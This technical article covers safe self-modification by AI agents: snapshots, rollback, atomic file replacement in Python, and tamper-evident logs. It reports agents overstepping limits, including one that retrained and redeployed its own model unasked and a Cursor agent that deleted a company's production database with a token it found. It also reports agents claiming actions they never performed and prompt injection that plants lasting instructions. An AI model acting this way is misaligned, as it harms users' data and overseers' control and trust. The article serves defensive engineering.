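# How an AI agent can change its own files safely: snapshots, atomic writes, hash checks and tamper-evident logs

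## The files an agent can change, and how a change goes wrong

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. The model requests an action, such as opening a file or running a command. A surrounding program, called the harness, carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then makes its next request. This repeats until the task ends. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, is a harness, and Claude is the model inside it. The paper *What makes a harness a harness* (2026) takes this example from Anthropic's documentation.

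A harness's jobs include building the prompt, processing the model's answers, calling tools and managing state (*Agentic Large Language Models*, 2026). In *Harness Engineering* (2026), Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues read the source code of eleven harnesses and found the same seven subsystems in all of them, including the loop, tools, memory, permissions and a way to add extensions. They also compared eight of the harnesses with versions from three months earlier and found that rules about behaviour were moving from the prompt into configuration, so settings files now govern more of what an agent does.

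The model itself carries nothing over from one session to the next. Whatever an agent retains is in storage, mostly in ordinary files that the harness reads when a session starts. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) calls these resources self-state. A resource belongs to self-state, whatever its file name, if changing it can influence the agent's future decisions, its use of tools or what it knows. The paper divides self-state into instructions, memory and configuration. Some agents can also change program code and even their model's weights, which are self-state by the same definition.

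| Part of self-state | What it holds | Typical place |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The agent's role and tone, rules of behaviour, guidance on tools | AGENTS.md, SOUL.md |
| Memory | Facts that outlast a task, logs of past sessions, notes on a topic | MEMORY.md |
| Configuration | Runtime settings, schedules for recurring actions | config.json |
| Code | The tools and the harness itself | The harness's source repository |
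| Weights | The numbers inside the model that training has set | Weight files on the machine that runs the model |

Nous Research's documentation page *Which File Does What?* gives an example from the open-source Hermes Agent. The user writes SOUL.md, which sets the agent's personality. The agent writes MEMORY.md, its notes on the working environment, and USER.md, its profile of the user, though the user can choose to approve each entry first. OpenClaw's *agent workspace* page describes a similar arrangement for that open-source agent, whose harness loads operating instructions from AGENTS.md at the start of every session.

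When a Hermes agent saves a note mid-session, the note reaches the disk immediately but enters the system prompt, the standing text at the start of the model's input, only when the next session begins. A mistake in the note therefore often affects later sessions rather than the session in which the agent wrote it.

*Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) separates changes to interpreted state, such as prompts and memory, from changes to tools and code. A new line in a prompt affects the agent only as far as the model follows it, whereas a new line in the harness runs regardless.

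An agent cannot change its weights if its model runs on a vendor's servers, but an open-weights model on the user's machine is a set of files like any other. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open-weights model with 27 billion parameters access to its own weights. Without any training run, the model wrote an edit that raised its accuracy by 6.6 percentage points on 490 problems it had never seen. In *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026), a model also writes programs that edit its weights, and an edit is kept only if it raises the score on test problems that the editing model never sees.

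### Two agents that changed themselves

Hope is the longest-running publicly documented deployment of Ouroboros, an open-source harness whose agent can rewrite its own code. In *Ouroboros*, Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues (2026), who built the system, followed Hope for 161 days up to 6 August 2026. During that time it talked with about 3,600 people by web chat, voice, email and other channels while modifying the program it ran on. They counted 1,085 self-modification commits (changes entered in a version-control system), close to seven a day, and attributed 94.2% of commits to the agent. Each repository change went through a review procedure before the agent ran on it.

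After people in public channels noticed that Hope sometimes sent the same message twice, it traced the fault and added a guard against duplicates. Its reviews of its own code also kept aborting, apparently because a model was unavailable. Hope found that the real cause was that the input was too long for the model, and rewrote the part that assembles it. This evidence covers a single lineage and comes from its own developers, so we can infer little from it about how often or how well other agents do the same. It does show that an agent can keep changing its own code for months while in use.

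Hope was built to change itself, but in September 2026 the security company Irregular described an agent that changed itself without being asked to. In the experiment behind Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, one open-weights model powered both a coding agent and the application that the agent maintained. The researchers asked the agent to fix wrong answers from the application. It identified the shared model as the cause, altered the model and deployed the new version, which changed both the application and every future instance of the agent. Nobody had told it to train or deploy a model. The experiment shows that a request to repair one thing can end in a change to the agent itself, but not how often this happens elsewhere, because the researchers had given the agent the means to do it.

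### The running example

Most changes to self-state are far smaller, but they can still go wrong. Suppose an agent works on a project whose tests take about 50 seconds. Its harness kills any command that runs longer than 30 seconds, the limit set by "timeout_sec" in config.json. The agent raises the limit to 60 and adds a line to its instruction file, rules.md, telling itself to run the whole test suite in a single command.

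The line in rules.md relies on the new value in config.json. If only one file changes, the agent's rules and settings disagree. If that file is rules.md, the agent starts the tests as instructed, and the harness stops them after 30 seconds every time. If it is config.json, the harness allows a minute, but the instructions were written for the shorter limit. The rules and settings can disagree even after both writes succeed. A harness that rereads config.json before each command but loads rules.md only at the start of a session uses the new limit with the old rules until the next session.

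### Five kinds of failure

If the machine loses power while the agent is saving config.json, the file may end at the colon after "timeout_sec". No JSON parser accepts that, so the harness either refuses to start or falls back on default values. A truncated rules.md is harder to notice, because half a page of instructions is still readable and the agent runs under fewer rules. OpenClaw's release notes *v2026.9.2* (2026) report that new instruction and identity files now appear only after a complete write, so a full disk during setup no longer leaves a truncated file. Files that earlier versions truncated still need repair. A crash can also happen between writing the two files, leaving both intact but only one updated.

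The second kind of failure can happen without a crash, when two agents write to the same file. Another agent reads config.json while the limit is still 30, spends a minute on a different setting, and then saves the whole file from its outdated copy. Both writes succeed, but the limit is back at 30 while rules.md still depends on a limit of 60. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) documents uncoordinated writes to the same or related files in long programming tasks and compares them to data races, a classic bug in parallel programs. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI and found only one file-writing tool, Claude Code's, that rejects a write based on an outdated reading of the file. In all 99 valid runs with a live model, the other edit still survived because the model reread the file or only appended to it, but nothing guarantees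 that a model will always do so. *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools* (2026), a study of bugs in the same three products, has one category for settings that revert or fail to take effect and another for configuration files that grow or become corrupted.

A change can also be wrong even when a single writer makes it and the file is written completely. If the agent assumes that the limit is in milliseconds when it is in seconds, it writes 60000. The file is valid JSON and every technical check passes, but a command that hangs now blocks the agent for nearly 17 hours. Fan and colleagues saw a drastic case with edits to weights. A smaller model of the same family, with 9 billion parameters, ran 18 tests on its own edits, submitted an edit that those tests did not support, and went from solving 47.5% of problems to none. Under a stricter protocol, which tested each edit once more on reserved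 problems, the larger model withdrew its edit and stayed unchanged in five of its first eight sessions.

Hostile text can also cause a change. While the agent looks up how to set the timeout, it may read a web page that contains instructions for agents and, as a result, add a second line to rules.md beneath its own. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection. Chen and colleagues liken it to the confused deputy, an old problem in computer security in which an outsider tricks a program into misusing its legitimate authority. The problem is worse when the agent changes its own files, because the effect persists. Li and colleagues found that in all three products a note the agent writes to its memory file comes back in the model's input at the next session, where it works as an instruction. MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques,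 adds that a change to a configuration file affects every agent that shares it and can switch off the settings that require human approval.

The last kind of failure is in the log. Six weeks after a change, someone finds the limit in config.json set to 60 and wants to know who changed it and why, but the log has no entry or a false one. The agent may have reported that it raised the limit when it never did. Li and colleagues describe this as an operation "claimed but not performed", a state that has no counterpart in operating systems. A correct entry may also be changed later, because the harness usually keeps its log in files that the agent's tools can modify. A false record doesn't damage config.json, but it undermines any investigation of the other four failures, because whoever looks into them starts from the log.

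### What a hash shows, and who can write to the safeguard

Several of the safeguards against these failures depend on cryptographic hash functions, which take an input of any length and return a short, fixed-length value called a digest. SHA-256, the usual choice, returns 256 bits, which programs print as 64 hexadecimal characters. The same input always gives the same digest, but changing the 3 in config.json to a 6 produces a digest that looks unrelated to the original. Some different files must share a SHA-256 digest, because there are more possible files than digests. Nobody is known to have found such a pair, so in practice files with equal digests can be treated as identical.

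A digest therefore shows only whether a file has exactly the same content as the file that was hashed earlier. It doesn't include an author, date or reason, and comparing two different digests doesn't show whether one character changed or the whole file did. Nor does a digest show whether the value in the file should be 60 or 60000. When Chen and colleagues ran a standard file-integrity checker, it raised an alarm in every harmless session in which an agent had updated its own files, because the checker flags legitimate changes too.

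Hashing also involves no secret, so anyone who can alter config.json can compute the digest of the altered file. If they can also write to the list of approved digests, they can replace the old digest with the new one, and the comparison will succeed.

The operating system decides which files an agent can change by checking the identity under which its process runs, called the principal. In the simplest case the principal is a user account. When a developer starts an agent from a terminal, the harness and the commands it launches normally run under the developer's own account, so the agent can write whatever the developer can write. Li and colleagues make the general point that the agent has no principal of its own, so an action prompted by a sentence on a web page has the same authority as one the user asked for. The backup folder, the list of digests, the log and the approval settings are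 also files, so the same rule applies to them. In the most permissive mode of each of the three products, the agent could write to its own settings file, although the experiment did not test whether the product then adopted the new settings.

In a 1972 planning study for the US Air Force, James Anderson required any mechanism that checks access to be impossible to bypass, protected from tampering by the programs it governs, and small enough to verify. An instruction in the agent's prompt ("never edit config.json without asking") fails all three requirements, as Li and colleagues argue, because the model may ignore it and other text in the same input may override it. A check inside one tool is better, but it covers only that tool, and agents usually have more than one way to write a file.

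A safeguard that an agent can change can fail by accident. Hope's second repair rewrote the code that assembles the material for reviews of Hope itself. Hope's developers say the repair improved those reviews, but a mistake in the same code would have weakened them.

Moving the safeguards to a separate principal solves the problem for the safeguards, but not for self-state, some of which the agent must be able to change to be useful. In tests by Chen and colleagues, backups under the agent's own account did not survive an attack that also targeted backups, while protected ones did. But when a line is added to a self-state file such as rules.md, the operating system may record the same account, file and kind of write whether the line came from the agent's own work or from a stranger's web page, so something has to check the change itself.

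Before a careful change to config.json and rules.md, a snapshot (a copy of both current files) is saved where the agent cannot write. The new versions are then written so that no reader sees a partial file or only one of the two changes. Their digests are recomputed and compared with the baseline, the last approved list of digests. A gate, a component the agent cannot modify, decides whether the change takes effect. The change and the decision are recorded in a log that reveals later tampering. If the change turns out badly, the snapshot is restored and the restoration is recorded too.

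## Snapshots and what they can restore

Suppose the new limit in config.json causes trouble and someone wants the old one back. The agent's command can't be reversed on its own, because setting "timeout_sec" to 60 leaves the same file whether the old value was 30, 45 or 300. If nobody saved the 30, it can't be recovered. *EvoUndo* (Sah, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses this same setting as an example and adds that if the file had no "timeout_sec" line before the change, the right repair is to delete the line rather than set it to any number.

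Some commands have an exact reverse. Renaming a file back undoes a rename, unless the first rename overwrote another file that already had the new name. So the reverse depends on the earlier state as well as the command. Sah and colleagues state this as a condition. Let s be the state before the change, m(s) the state after it, and w(s) the information saved beforehand. A recovery program u works if u(m(s), w(s)) = s. For the timeout, w(s) has to contain the number 30 and the fact that the line existed. A snapshot is the simplest choice of w(s) because it keeps everything the change will touch.

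### What to save, and when

In the running example, the agent changes one number in config.json and adds one line to rules.md, but the snapshot needs the whole old text of both files. It also needs a record of which paths were empty. If the change creates a third file, such as a script that runs the test suite, undoing it means deleting the script, and the restoring program needs that record to do so. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a recovery layer that reverts modified files, brings back deleted ones and removes those that the agent created. *Chronicle*, the manual for the snapshot component of the OpenParallax agent system, describes a simpler design that takes no snapshot when the agent creates a file, since there is no old content to copy, so rolling back leaves the new file in place.

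A snapshot also needs to record file permissions. If config.json contains a password, its owner has probably made it unreadable for other accounts, and a restore that recreates the file with default permissions exposes the password. Git, the version-control system that several agent products use for snapshots, records whether a file is executable but not who owns it or who may read it. A Git-based snapshot therefore needs a separate list of owners and permissions.

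The snapshot should also record which versions of the harness, model and tools were running, because an old config.json may not work with a newer harness. A session that has already loaded the new rules.md keeps using it even after the old file is back, so the restore has to include a restart.

AgentRewind leaves files of passwords and keys out of its snapshots. This avoids spreading copies of them, but it also means that a restore can't repair those files. Sah and colleagues would accept secrets in snapshots only if the copies are encrypted, protected by access controls and kept for a limited time.

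An agent should take one snapshot for the whole change, just before the first write. Chronicle instead copies one file before each write, so the running example produces two snapshots, one of the old config.json and one of the old rules.md. Undoing the change requires restoring both, and Chronicle can group snapshots so that they roll back together.

Most products take snapshots automatically, so they miss any change that doesn't set off the trigger. Chronicle takes one only when the agent uses its write, delete or move tool, so a shell command that rewrites config.json leaves no snapshot. Hermes Agent also recognises a list of destructive terminal commands, including rm, mv and sed -i, but a Python script that opens config.json and rewrites it is not on the list. Hermes also lets a change go ahead when the snapshot fails, and Chronicle does the same with files it cannot read, which it skips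 silently. That may be reasonable for ordinary project files, where an interruption is worse than a lost version. For self-state I would want the change blocked, because one that nobody can undo may affect every later session.

Another program can also change files after the snapshot program copies one and before it copies the next. For example, the snapshot program might copy config.json while the limit is 30. A second agent then raises the limit to 60 and changes rules.md to rely on the new value, and the snapshot program copies the new rules.md. The snapshot now contains the old limit and the new rule, a combination that never existed on disk. Restoring it would make the two files contradict each other, which is the problem the snapshot was meant to fix.

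One remedy is a lock that every writer uses. If some writers don't use it, the program can hash both originals, copy them, hash the originals and copies again, and start over if any hash has changed. A third remedy is to freeze everything while taking the snapshot. The cloud service E2B, which runs agents in isolated virtual machines called sandboxes, briefly pauses the sandbox while it captures the files and memory. If the freeze falls between the agent's own two writes, the snapshot will still contain a half-finished change. A plain copy of a database file taken in the middle of a write may be unusable, so databases come with their own backup commands.

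### Four ways to store a snapshot

Plain copying needs no special software, and anyone can open the copies, but each snapshot stores every file in full. This takes little space for config.json and a lot for weights. A model with 27 billion parameters, like the one that Fan and colleagues let edit itself, takes about 54 GB at two bytes per parameter.

An agent can keep its snapshots in a separate Git repository, often called a shadow repository. This lets it save a version at every step without adding commits to the project's own history. Git can also show the differences between versions without extra tools.

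Git indexes stored content by digest, and a program can do the same without Git. The program stores each file's content under its SHA-256 digest, and a snapshot is a list of paths with their digests, permissions and a mark for paths that were empty. If 20 snapshots contain the same rules.md, the store holds one copy. A restore can also verify the content by checking that it still hashes to the name it is stored under. Deletion needs more care, because removing one snapshot must not remove content that another still lists. The first version of Hermes gave every project its own complete repository, with a clean-up routine that did nothing, and the stores grew without limit. The current version shares one store across all projects.

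File systems such as ZFS and Btrfs take a snapshot by marking their current blocks as belonging to it and writing later changes elsewhere. The snapshot therefore takes up almost no space at first and grows as files change. It captures a whole file system (in Btrfs, a subvolume) at a single moment, whichever program wrote the files, which solves both the trigger problem and the two-file problem. However, it is coarse, and it is stored only on the same disk as the original until someone copies it elsewhere.

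*Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) groups 12 agent systems by whether a rollback restores the framework's own records (such as the conversation), the working folder, or the whole machine. The table combines its findings on Hermes, the coding agent Cline and E2B with the products' documentation.

| Method | Example | Cost | Coverage | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain copies | OpenParallax's Chronicle | A full copy of each touched file | Existing files touched by three tools | By default 50 snapshots, at most 30 days old |
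| Separate Git store | Hermes Agent, Cline | New content only | Project files; Hermes skips files over 10 MB and folders with more than 50,000 files | Hermes: 20 per project, 500 MB in all; Cline: no default limit |
| Storage indexed by digest | Git's object store | One copy of each distinct content | Whatever the list of paths includes | Until no remaining snapshot lists the content |
| File-system snapshot | ZFS, Btrfs | Old versions of changed blocks | Every file in the file system or subvolume | Until someone deletes it |
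| Whole-machine snapshot | E2B | Files and memory, with a short pause | Files, memory and running processes | No default limit |

Storage indexed by digest is probably the best choice for instructions and settings, which are small text files. Weights need file-system snapshots, and they would exceed Hermes's 10 MB limit anyway.

### Hermes Agent's rollback

Nous Research's *Checkpoints and /rollback* describes snapshots in Hermes Agent, which calls them "checkpoints". The feature is off by default because most users never roll back and the snapshots take up space. When it is on, Hermes keeps the snapshots in a Git store in the user's home folder and doesn't change the project's own Git history.

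Suppose the agent edits config.json and rules.md while answering one request. Before the first write, Hermes finds the project's main folder and records its files in the store. It takes at most one snapshot per folder per turn, so both old files end up in the same snapshot. If the agent instead edits rules.md one turn later, there are two snapshots, and the newer one contains the new config.json and the old rules.md. Restoring the newer one undoes only the edit to rules.md.

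The command /rollback lists the snapshots, and /rollback diff 1 shows what has changed since the first on the list. Then /rollback 1 carries out the restore in four steps:

1. Hermes checks that the snapshot exists in the store.
2. It takes a new snapshot of the current files, so that the user can undo the rollback itself.
3. It restores the files that the agent changed.
4. It removes the last turn from the conversation, so that the agent doesn't continue from a memory of edits that no longer exist.

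The third step depends on hashes. After each successful write with one of its two file tools, Hermes records the file's hash in a ledger. During a rollback, it hashes the current file and compares the two. If they differ, someone else has edited the file since, or Hermes never wrote it, so Hermes leaves the file unchanged and lists it in the output.

This protects the user's work, but it can undo only part of a change. If the user has corrected a typo in rules.md after the agent's edit, the rollback restores 30 in config.json but keeps the rules.md that relies on 60. To catch this, the user has to notice rules.md in the list of skipped files. Adding --all to the command restores both files, which leaves the user's correction only in the snapshot from the second step.

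The ledger records writes by the two file tools but not by terminal commands. If the agent changes config.json with `sed -i`, Hermes takes a snapshot, but the file's digest doesn't match anything in the ledger. Under the documented rule, a normal rollback would treat the agent's edit as the user's and keep it.

Hermes refuses a full rollback to a snapshot if the project folder contained another Git repository, because the snapshot holds only a reference to that repository, not its files. It refuses before changing anything, which is better than reporting success for files it never saved. It also takes no snapshots when the agent's terminal runs in a container, because the file paths then refer to files inside the container.

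### Undo programs written by a model

Some of a harness's state is not in files. A harness may pass each request through middleware, a chain of processing steps whose order matters. It may also register functions that run when an event occurs, or hold network connections open. EvoUndo tests whether a model can write a change to this kind of state and the program that undoes it at the same time.

Sah and colleagues simulated a harness with all these parts and set 600 tasks, 100 each on configuration, tools, middleware, event listeners, resources such as files and connections, and combinations of these. The open-weights model gpt-oss-120b had one attempt at each task. Its answer had to include the change, a program to save the old values, a recovery program, and a list of the parts the change affects.

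A checker then ran the whole cycle (save, change, undo) from many different starting states and compared the final state with the starting one. For example, the timeout might be 0, or a tool with the same name might already exist. An answer had to pass in all ten development states and in at least 19 of 20 states in each of two hidden sets. The checker also traced the change's effects independently and rejected any answer whose list omitted any of them.

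In 478 of the 600 tasks, the change made the agent better at its job. Of those changes, 281 also passed the recovery test and 197 (41%) failed it, leaving no reliable way to undo them. The failure rate depended heavily on the kind of change. None of the 197 failures were in the configuration family, where 96 of 100 answers passed everything. In the middleware family, 75 useful changes failed the recovery test and one passed. A configuration change such as setting a timeout is easy to undo, provided that something saves the old value.

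The researchers then froze the 197 changes and let the model revise only the other parts of its answers, up to four times, with feedback from the checker. None of the four styles of feedback they tried repaired any of the 197. Starting over without feedback repaired six. The same methods had done well on 120 answers that the researchers had broken on purpose, where feedback that named the type of defect repaired 114.

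Part of the explanation is that recovery programs must be written in a language with a fixed set of operations. The simpler of the two languages could restore settings, prompts, tools and routing (which model handles a request), but could not put a middleware step back in its old position. Sah and colleagues measured the effect of the language with a deterministic solver that had access to information withheld from the model. With the simpler language, the solver recovered 48 of the 197 changes. With the richer one, which added ordered sequences, listeners, files, connections and undoing several steps in reverse order, it recovered 191. The researchers attribute the six remaining failures to shortcomings of the solver.

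They then gave the model each language with two levels of feedback. This is how many of the 197 it repaired within four attempts:

| Feedback | Simpler language | Richer language |
|---|---|---|
| Which part of the harness failed | 0 | 180 |
| The same, plus exact locations, the order of effects and the remaining differences | 38 | 167 |

All 38 repairs in the simpler language were among the 48 that the solver had shown to be possible. So the model had two separate problems. It didn't know where the damage was, and it often had no operation that could mend it. With the richer language, detailed feedback made results slightly worse, but when the researchers ran 96 of the tasks on a second model, Qwen3.8-27B, detail helped a little or made no clear difference. The richer language also helped Qwen, but by less. On the 48 of those tasks that only the richer language could solve, Qwen repaired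 18 with the brief feedback, against 47 for gpt-oss-120b.

An ordinary snapshot of just the affected values still worked better than EvoUndo's programs wherever the two were compared. Each of 300 new tasks involved making one change, then a second legitimate change, and trying to undo only the first. Restoring a full snapshot failed every time because it wiped out the second change. The narrow snapshot succeeded in all 300 tasks when the second change was in a different part of the harness, and in 159 when it was in the same part. EvoUndo's programs succeeded in 243 and 131, respectively, and never in a task where the narrow snapshot failed.

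Written undo programs could still be worth having for state that no program can copy and put back, such as a live connection, but Sah and colleagues haven't shown that they work better there. The study was also limited because its harness was a simulation without external services and the model couldn't choose a change that was easier to undo. The recovery test can also pass bad programs. With two development states, 16.8% of the programs that passed later failed a test on 100 hidden states. With 20 development states none did, but the share of tasks that ended with a working recovery fell from 49.7% to 35.0%.

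### Choosing a recovery point

The latest snapshot is often the wrong one to restore. Suppose the agent wrote 60000 into config.json on Monday, confusing seconds with milliseconds, and changed an unrelated setting on Tuesday. Tuesday's snapshot dates from just before that day's change, so it contains the 60000. A malicious line in rules.md is worse, because it may go unnoticed for weeks while every new snapshot includes it.

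If a fault persisted once it appeared, a binary search can find the last snapshot taken before it. Each step checks the middle snapshot of those remaining and discards the half that cannot contain the answer. With 20 snapshots, this takes at most five checks.

Restoring a good snapshot only works if it still exists. Hermes keeps 20 per project, and an agent that edits files in 20 turns a day uses them up in a day. It also deletes a project's snapshots after seven days without activity. Neither rule would keep the snapshot needed to undo a wrong timeout that someone discovers after six weeks. For the agent's own state, it makes sense to keep the last few versions that a person approved, exempt from the 20-snapshot limit.

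Going further back also discards more legitimate work, as the full snapshots in the EvoUndo comparison did. Chronicle's rollback overwrites the current file without saving it first, so its manual recommends taking a new snapshot beforehand if the current state might be worth keeping. It is often better to read only the needed value from the old snapshot, here the 30, and write it into today's config.json. That write is a new change to self-state and needs the same checks as any other.

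For ordinary task errors, there is evidence that letting the agent choose the recovery point works. AgentRewind saves the conversation and the working folder together at each step, using a Git store outside that folder. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it picks from a list of up to 80 earlier points and writes a note to take back, for example about an approach that failed. On 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 completed 87.8% with this tool, 62.2% when it could only carry on, and 78.0% when it started over with notes from failed attempts. The smaller GPT-5.4 mini completed 51.2%, 33.7% and 43.1%, respectively.

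In those tasks, the agent learned from a hidden test each time that its work was still wrong, and nobody was trying to mislead it. An agent with a bad line in rules.md has neither advantage. The line would influence its choice of snapshot, and it might well pick one that keeps the line. The agent can usefully propose a recovery point for its own instructions, but someone or something else should decide.

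### What a restore leaves as it was

Restoring files leaves everything outside the snapshot in its current state, and that combination of old files and newer state may never have existed before. Wu and colleagues describe an agent that patches a faulty file, tests it and notes that the tests passed. If a rollback brings back the old file but keeps the note, the agent may submit the faulty version without testing it again. Cline lets the user restore files, conversation or both, so restoring only the files can create this mismatch. Hermes removes one turn of conversation, which prevents the mismatch only if all the conclusions the agent drew from the change are in that turn.

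Restoring a snapshot doesn't undo actions the agent has taken in the outside world since then, such as sending an email or paying an invoice. Reversing them takes a new action, like a refund, and some can't be reversed. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offer any kind of rollback, and that fewer still can undo external effects.

Restoring an agent can also make it repeat an external action, since it returns to a moment when it hadn't yet acted. *ACRFence* (2026) tested this with Claude Code running on the model Qwen3-32B. The snapshot came after the agent had verified an action but before it carried out the irreversible step. The agent repeated the step in all ten trials with a restore and in none of the ten without one. Ten trials in one set-up can't give a general rate, but the mechanism is clear enough. The defence is to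 keep the record of external actions out of the rollback, so that the restored agent can see what it has already done. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a runtime that controls what agents may do, keeps the records of an agent's past external effects when it restores the agent.

Restoring a file can bring back revoked permissions in the same way. Suppose config.json also lists the folders in which the agent may write, and the user removed one of them last week. Restoring a version from two weeks ago brings back both the limit of 30 and access to that folder. Agent libOS handles a related case, starting a new agent from a saved state. It compares the saved permissions with the current ones and drops any that have expired or been revoked.

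Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations*, treat the problem more generally, starting from the principle that the identity of an agent's files should not determine its authority. Two copies of the same agent have identical digests, and if each inherits a spending limit of 100 units, together they can spend 200. Restoring an old version creates a similar copy at a later time.

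In their protocol, a ledger outside the agent gives each installed version a new number and its own record of what it may do. Rolling back means installing the old files as a new version, with new evidence and a new approval. The restored version doesn't automatically regain its old permissions, and anything earlier versions used still counts against the limit. In their tests, after one version had used 90 of 100 permitted tokens, its successor could use only the remaining 10. The ledger also retires the old version in the same step that activates the new one, so the two are never authorized at the same time.

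Zhu and Wang prove that this holds under ten assumptions. The most demanding is that every protected action passes through a broker, a program that checks the action against the ledger before allowing it. They also ran 32 test cases, 14 to allow and 18 to refuse, and the protocol decided all of them correctly. A simpler rule that compares each new version with a fixed ceiling got 29 right. Refusing every version whose files had changed got 18 right, since it also blocked all the harmless changes. Zhu and Wang designed the cases to show differences between the rules, so the scores are weak evidence of how often such failures occur in practice. The prototype also doesn't verify who is making a request, which a real system would have to do.

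For a single agent with two files, a modest version of this is enough. The permissions can stay in a file that the rollback doesn't touch, or the rollback code can compare the restored permissions with the current ones and keep the stricter set.

### Keeping snapshots out of the agent's reach

On 24 April 2026, the date in the AI Incident Database's *Railway API* entry, an AI agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. According to founder Jer Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent was the coding tool Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working in a test environment. When it ran into a credential problem, it tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. It searched for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane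 had created that token to manage web domains, but it also allowed deletions. The deletion took a single request and nine seconds, and Railway's interface required no confirmation.

The volume held live customer data, and Crane wrote that its backups were stored in the same volume and were lost with it. The most recent other copy was three months old. PocketOS restored that copy and began to reconstruct the missing bookings from payment records, calendars and emails.

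Railway later got the data back, apparently in full according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote that the company also keeps disaster backups at another site, whether or not a customer has set up any. He said the agent's request had also deleted the entries for the customer's own backups, which made them look unavailable, but he didn't specify which copy the recovery used. A reply in a Railway forum thread, *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, mentions a snapshot that Railway keeps in case someone deletes a whole volume, and treats data deleted by a command inside a database as a very different case.

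Two design choices made the loss easy. The token covered the whole account, although Railway offers narrower ones, and Abdelwahab conceded that the process for creating tokens didn't make the choice obvious. The dashboard also delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the interface the agent used carried them out immediately. Railway has since applied the delay to both and to the deletion of backups.

PocketOS lost a customer database, but an agent could lose its own files in the same kind of accident. Hermes keeps its snapshots in the user's home folder, and Chronicle keeps them in a subfolder of the agent's workspace. Unless something else protects these folders, an agent whose commands run under the user's account can delete the snapshots along with the originals, as in the attack that Chen and colleagues tested.

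The remedy is to have a process under a different principal take the snapshots. The agent can request snapshots and read old ones, but it has no permission to overwrite or delete them. A copy on another machine protects against disk loss. Railway's documentation describes a good way to restore volume backups. The restored copy appears next to the original, which stays intact, and the user reviews the switch before it takes effect.

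Retention limits can still defeat these protections. If the store keeps only the latest 20 snapshots, an agent without delete permission can remove every older copy by requesting 20 new ones. A loop that keeps rewriting config.json could do this by accident. A minimum age before deletion, like Railway's 48 hours, prevents this, but the snapshot process then needs either enough disk space for the extra copies or a limit on how often the agent can request them.

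## Replacing one file atomically

With the snapshot saved, the agent can write the new config.json. Python's `open("config.json", "w")` and the shell's `>` both overwrite a file by cutting it to zero length and then writing the new text, so the file is empty in between. A longer file such as rules.md also spends some time with only its first part written.

A process that reads the file at that moment gets the empty or partial version. The gap is short, but a harness that rereads its settings all day may well hit it eventually. For example, an older copy of OpenClaw's configuration code rereads the settings file once its cache is 200 milliseconds old. If the text doesn't parse, the code logs an error and returns an empty configuration, and the harness carries on without any of the user's settings.

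A crash can leave a file permanently half-changed. A power cut can damage it even after the program has finished, because a write call only copies data into the page cache, which is in the operating system's memory. The system writes the data to disk later, and not necessarily in the order the program wrote it. *All File Systems Are Not Created Equal* (Pillai, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a program that appends two characters to a file. After a crash, the file has its new length but contains garbage, because the length reached the disk before the characters did. Overwriting a file without truncating it first doesn't solve the problem, because a write that covers several disk blocks can stop partway and leave new text followed by old.

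### The procedure

The way round this is to leave the old file alone, write the new version beside it under another name, and then move the new file onto the old name. In Python, on Linux or macOS, for a file that already exists:

```python
import os, stat, tempfile

def replace_file(path, data):            # data: the whole new content, as bytes
    folder = os.path.dirname(os.path.abspath(path))
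    mode = stat.S_IMODE(os.stat(path).st_mode)
    fd, tmp = tempfile.mkstemp(dir=folder, suffix=".tmp")  # 1. same folder
    try:
        with os.fdopen(fd, "wb") as f:
            f.write(data)                # 2. every byte
            f.flush()
            os.fchmod(fd, mode)
            os.fsync(fd)                 # 3. the content reaches the disk
        os.replace(tmp, path)            # 4. the new file takes the old name
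    except BaseException:
        os.unlink(tmp)
        raise
    d = os.open(folder, os.O_RDONLY)
    try:
        os.fsync(d)                      # 5. the name reaches the disk
    finally:
        os.close(d)
```

The temporary file needs a name that no other process is using. With a fixed name such as config.json.tmp, two processes could write to the same temporary file at once, and one of them would then replace the original file with the mixed contents.

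In step 2, a raw write call may write only some of the bytes, for example when the disk is nearly full. A program that ignores the returned byte count will then rename a truncated file into place. Python's file objects either write everything or raise an error. They also hold small writes in a buffer, so the code calls `f.flush()` before the fsync. Otherwise, the fsync would run while the new text was still inside the Python process.

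The fsync in step 3 returns only when the drive has reported the content as stored. If a program leaves it out, the rename can reach the disk before the content does, and a power cut at that point leaves config.json empty or incomplete, with the old version gone. This problem affected many programs when the Linux file system ext4 introduced delayed allocation, which puts off choosing disk blocks for new data. Pillai and colleagues describe the bug reports and widespread data loss that followed, and the eventual change to the file system. Many file systems now detect when a program writes a file and then renames it, and write the data out early, but this is a heuristic and its details vary.

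Step 4 switches the name to the new file in a single operation. A process that opens config.json just before the switch gets the old file, one that opens it just after gets the new file, and no process finds the name missing. Deleting the old file first would leave a moment when the name is missing. HSQLDB, a database, deleted the old file first when Pillai and colleagues examined it, and a crash could leave its files in a state it could not handle.

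Step 5 flushes the directory because it holds the file's name, and the system otherwise writes it to disk on its own schedule. Without this flush, a power cut can bring back the old config.json. The old file is complete, so nothing looks broken, but the limit is 30 again while the log shows 60, and rules.md may already depend on the new limit.

So rename determines what other processes see while the machine is running, and fsync determines what is on the disk after a power failure:

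| Version of the procedure | What another process can read | What a power cut can leave |
|---|---|---|
| Overwrite in place | Empty, partial or whole file | Empty, partial or mixed file |
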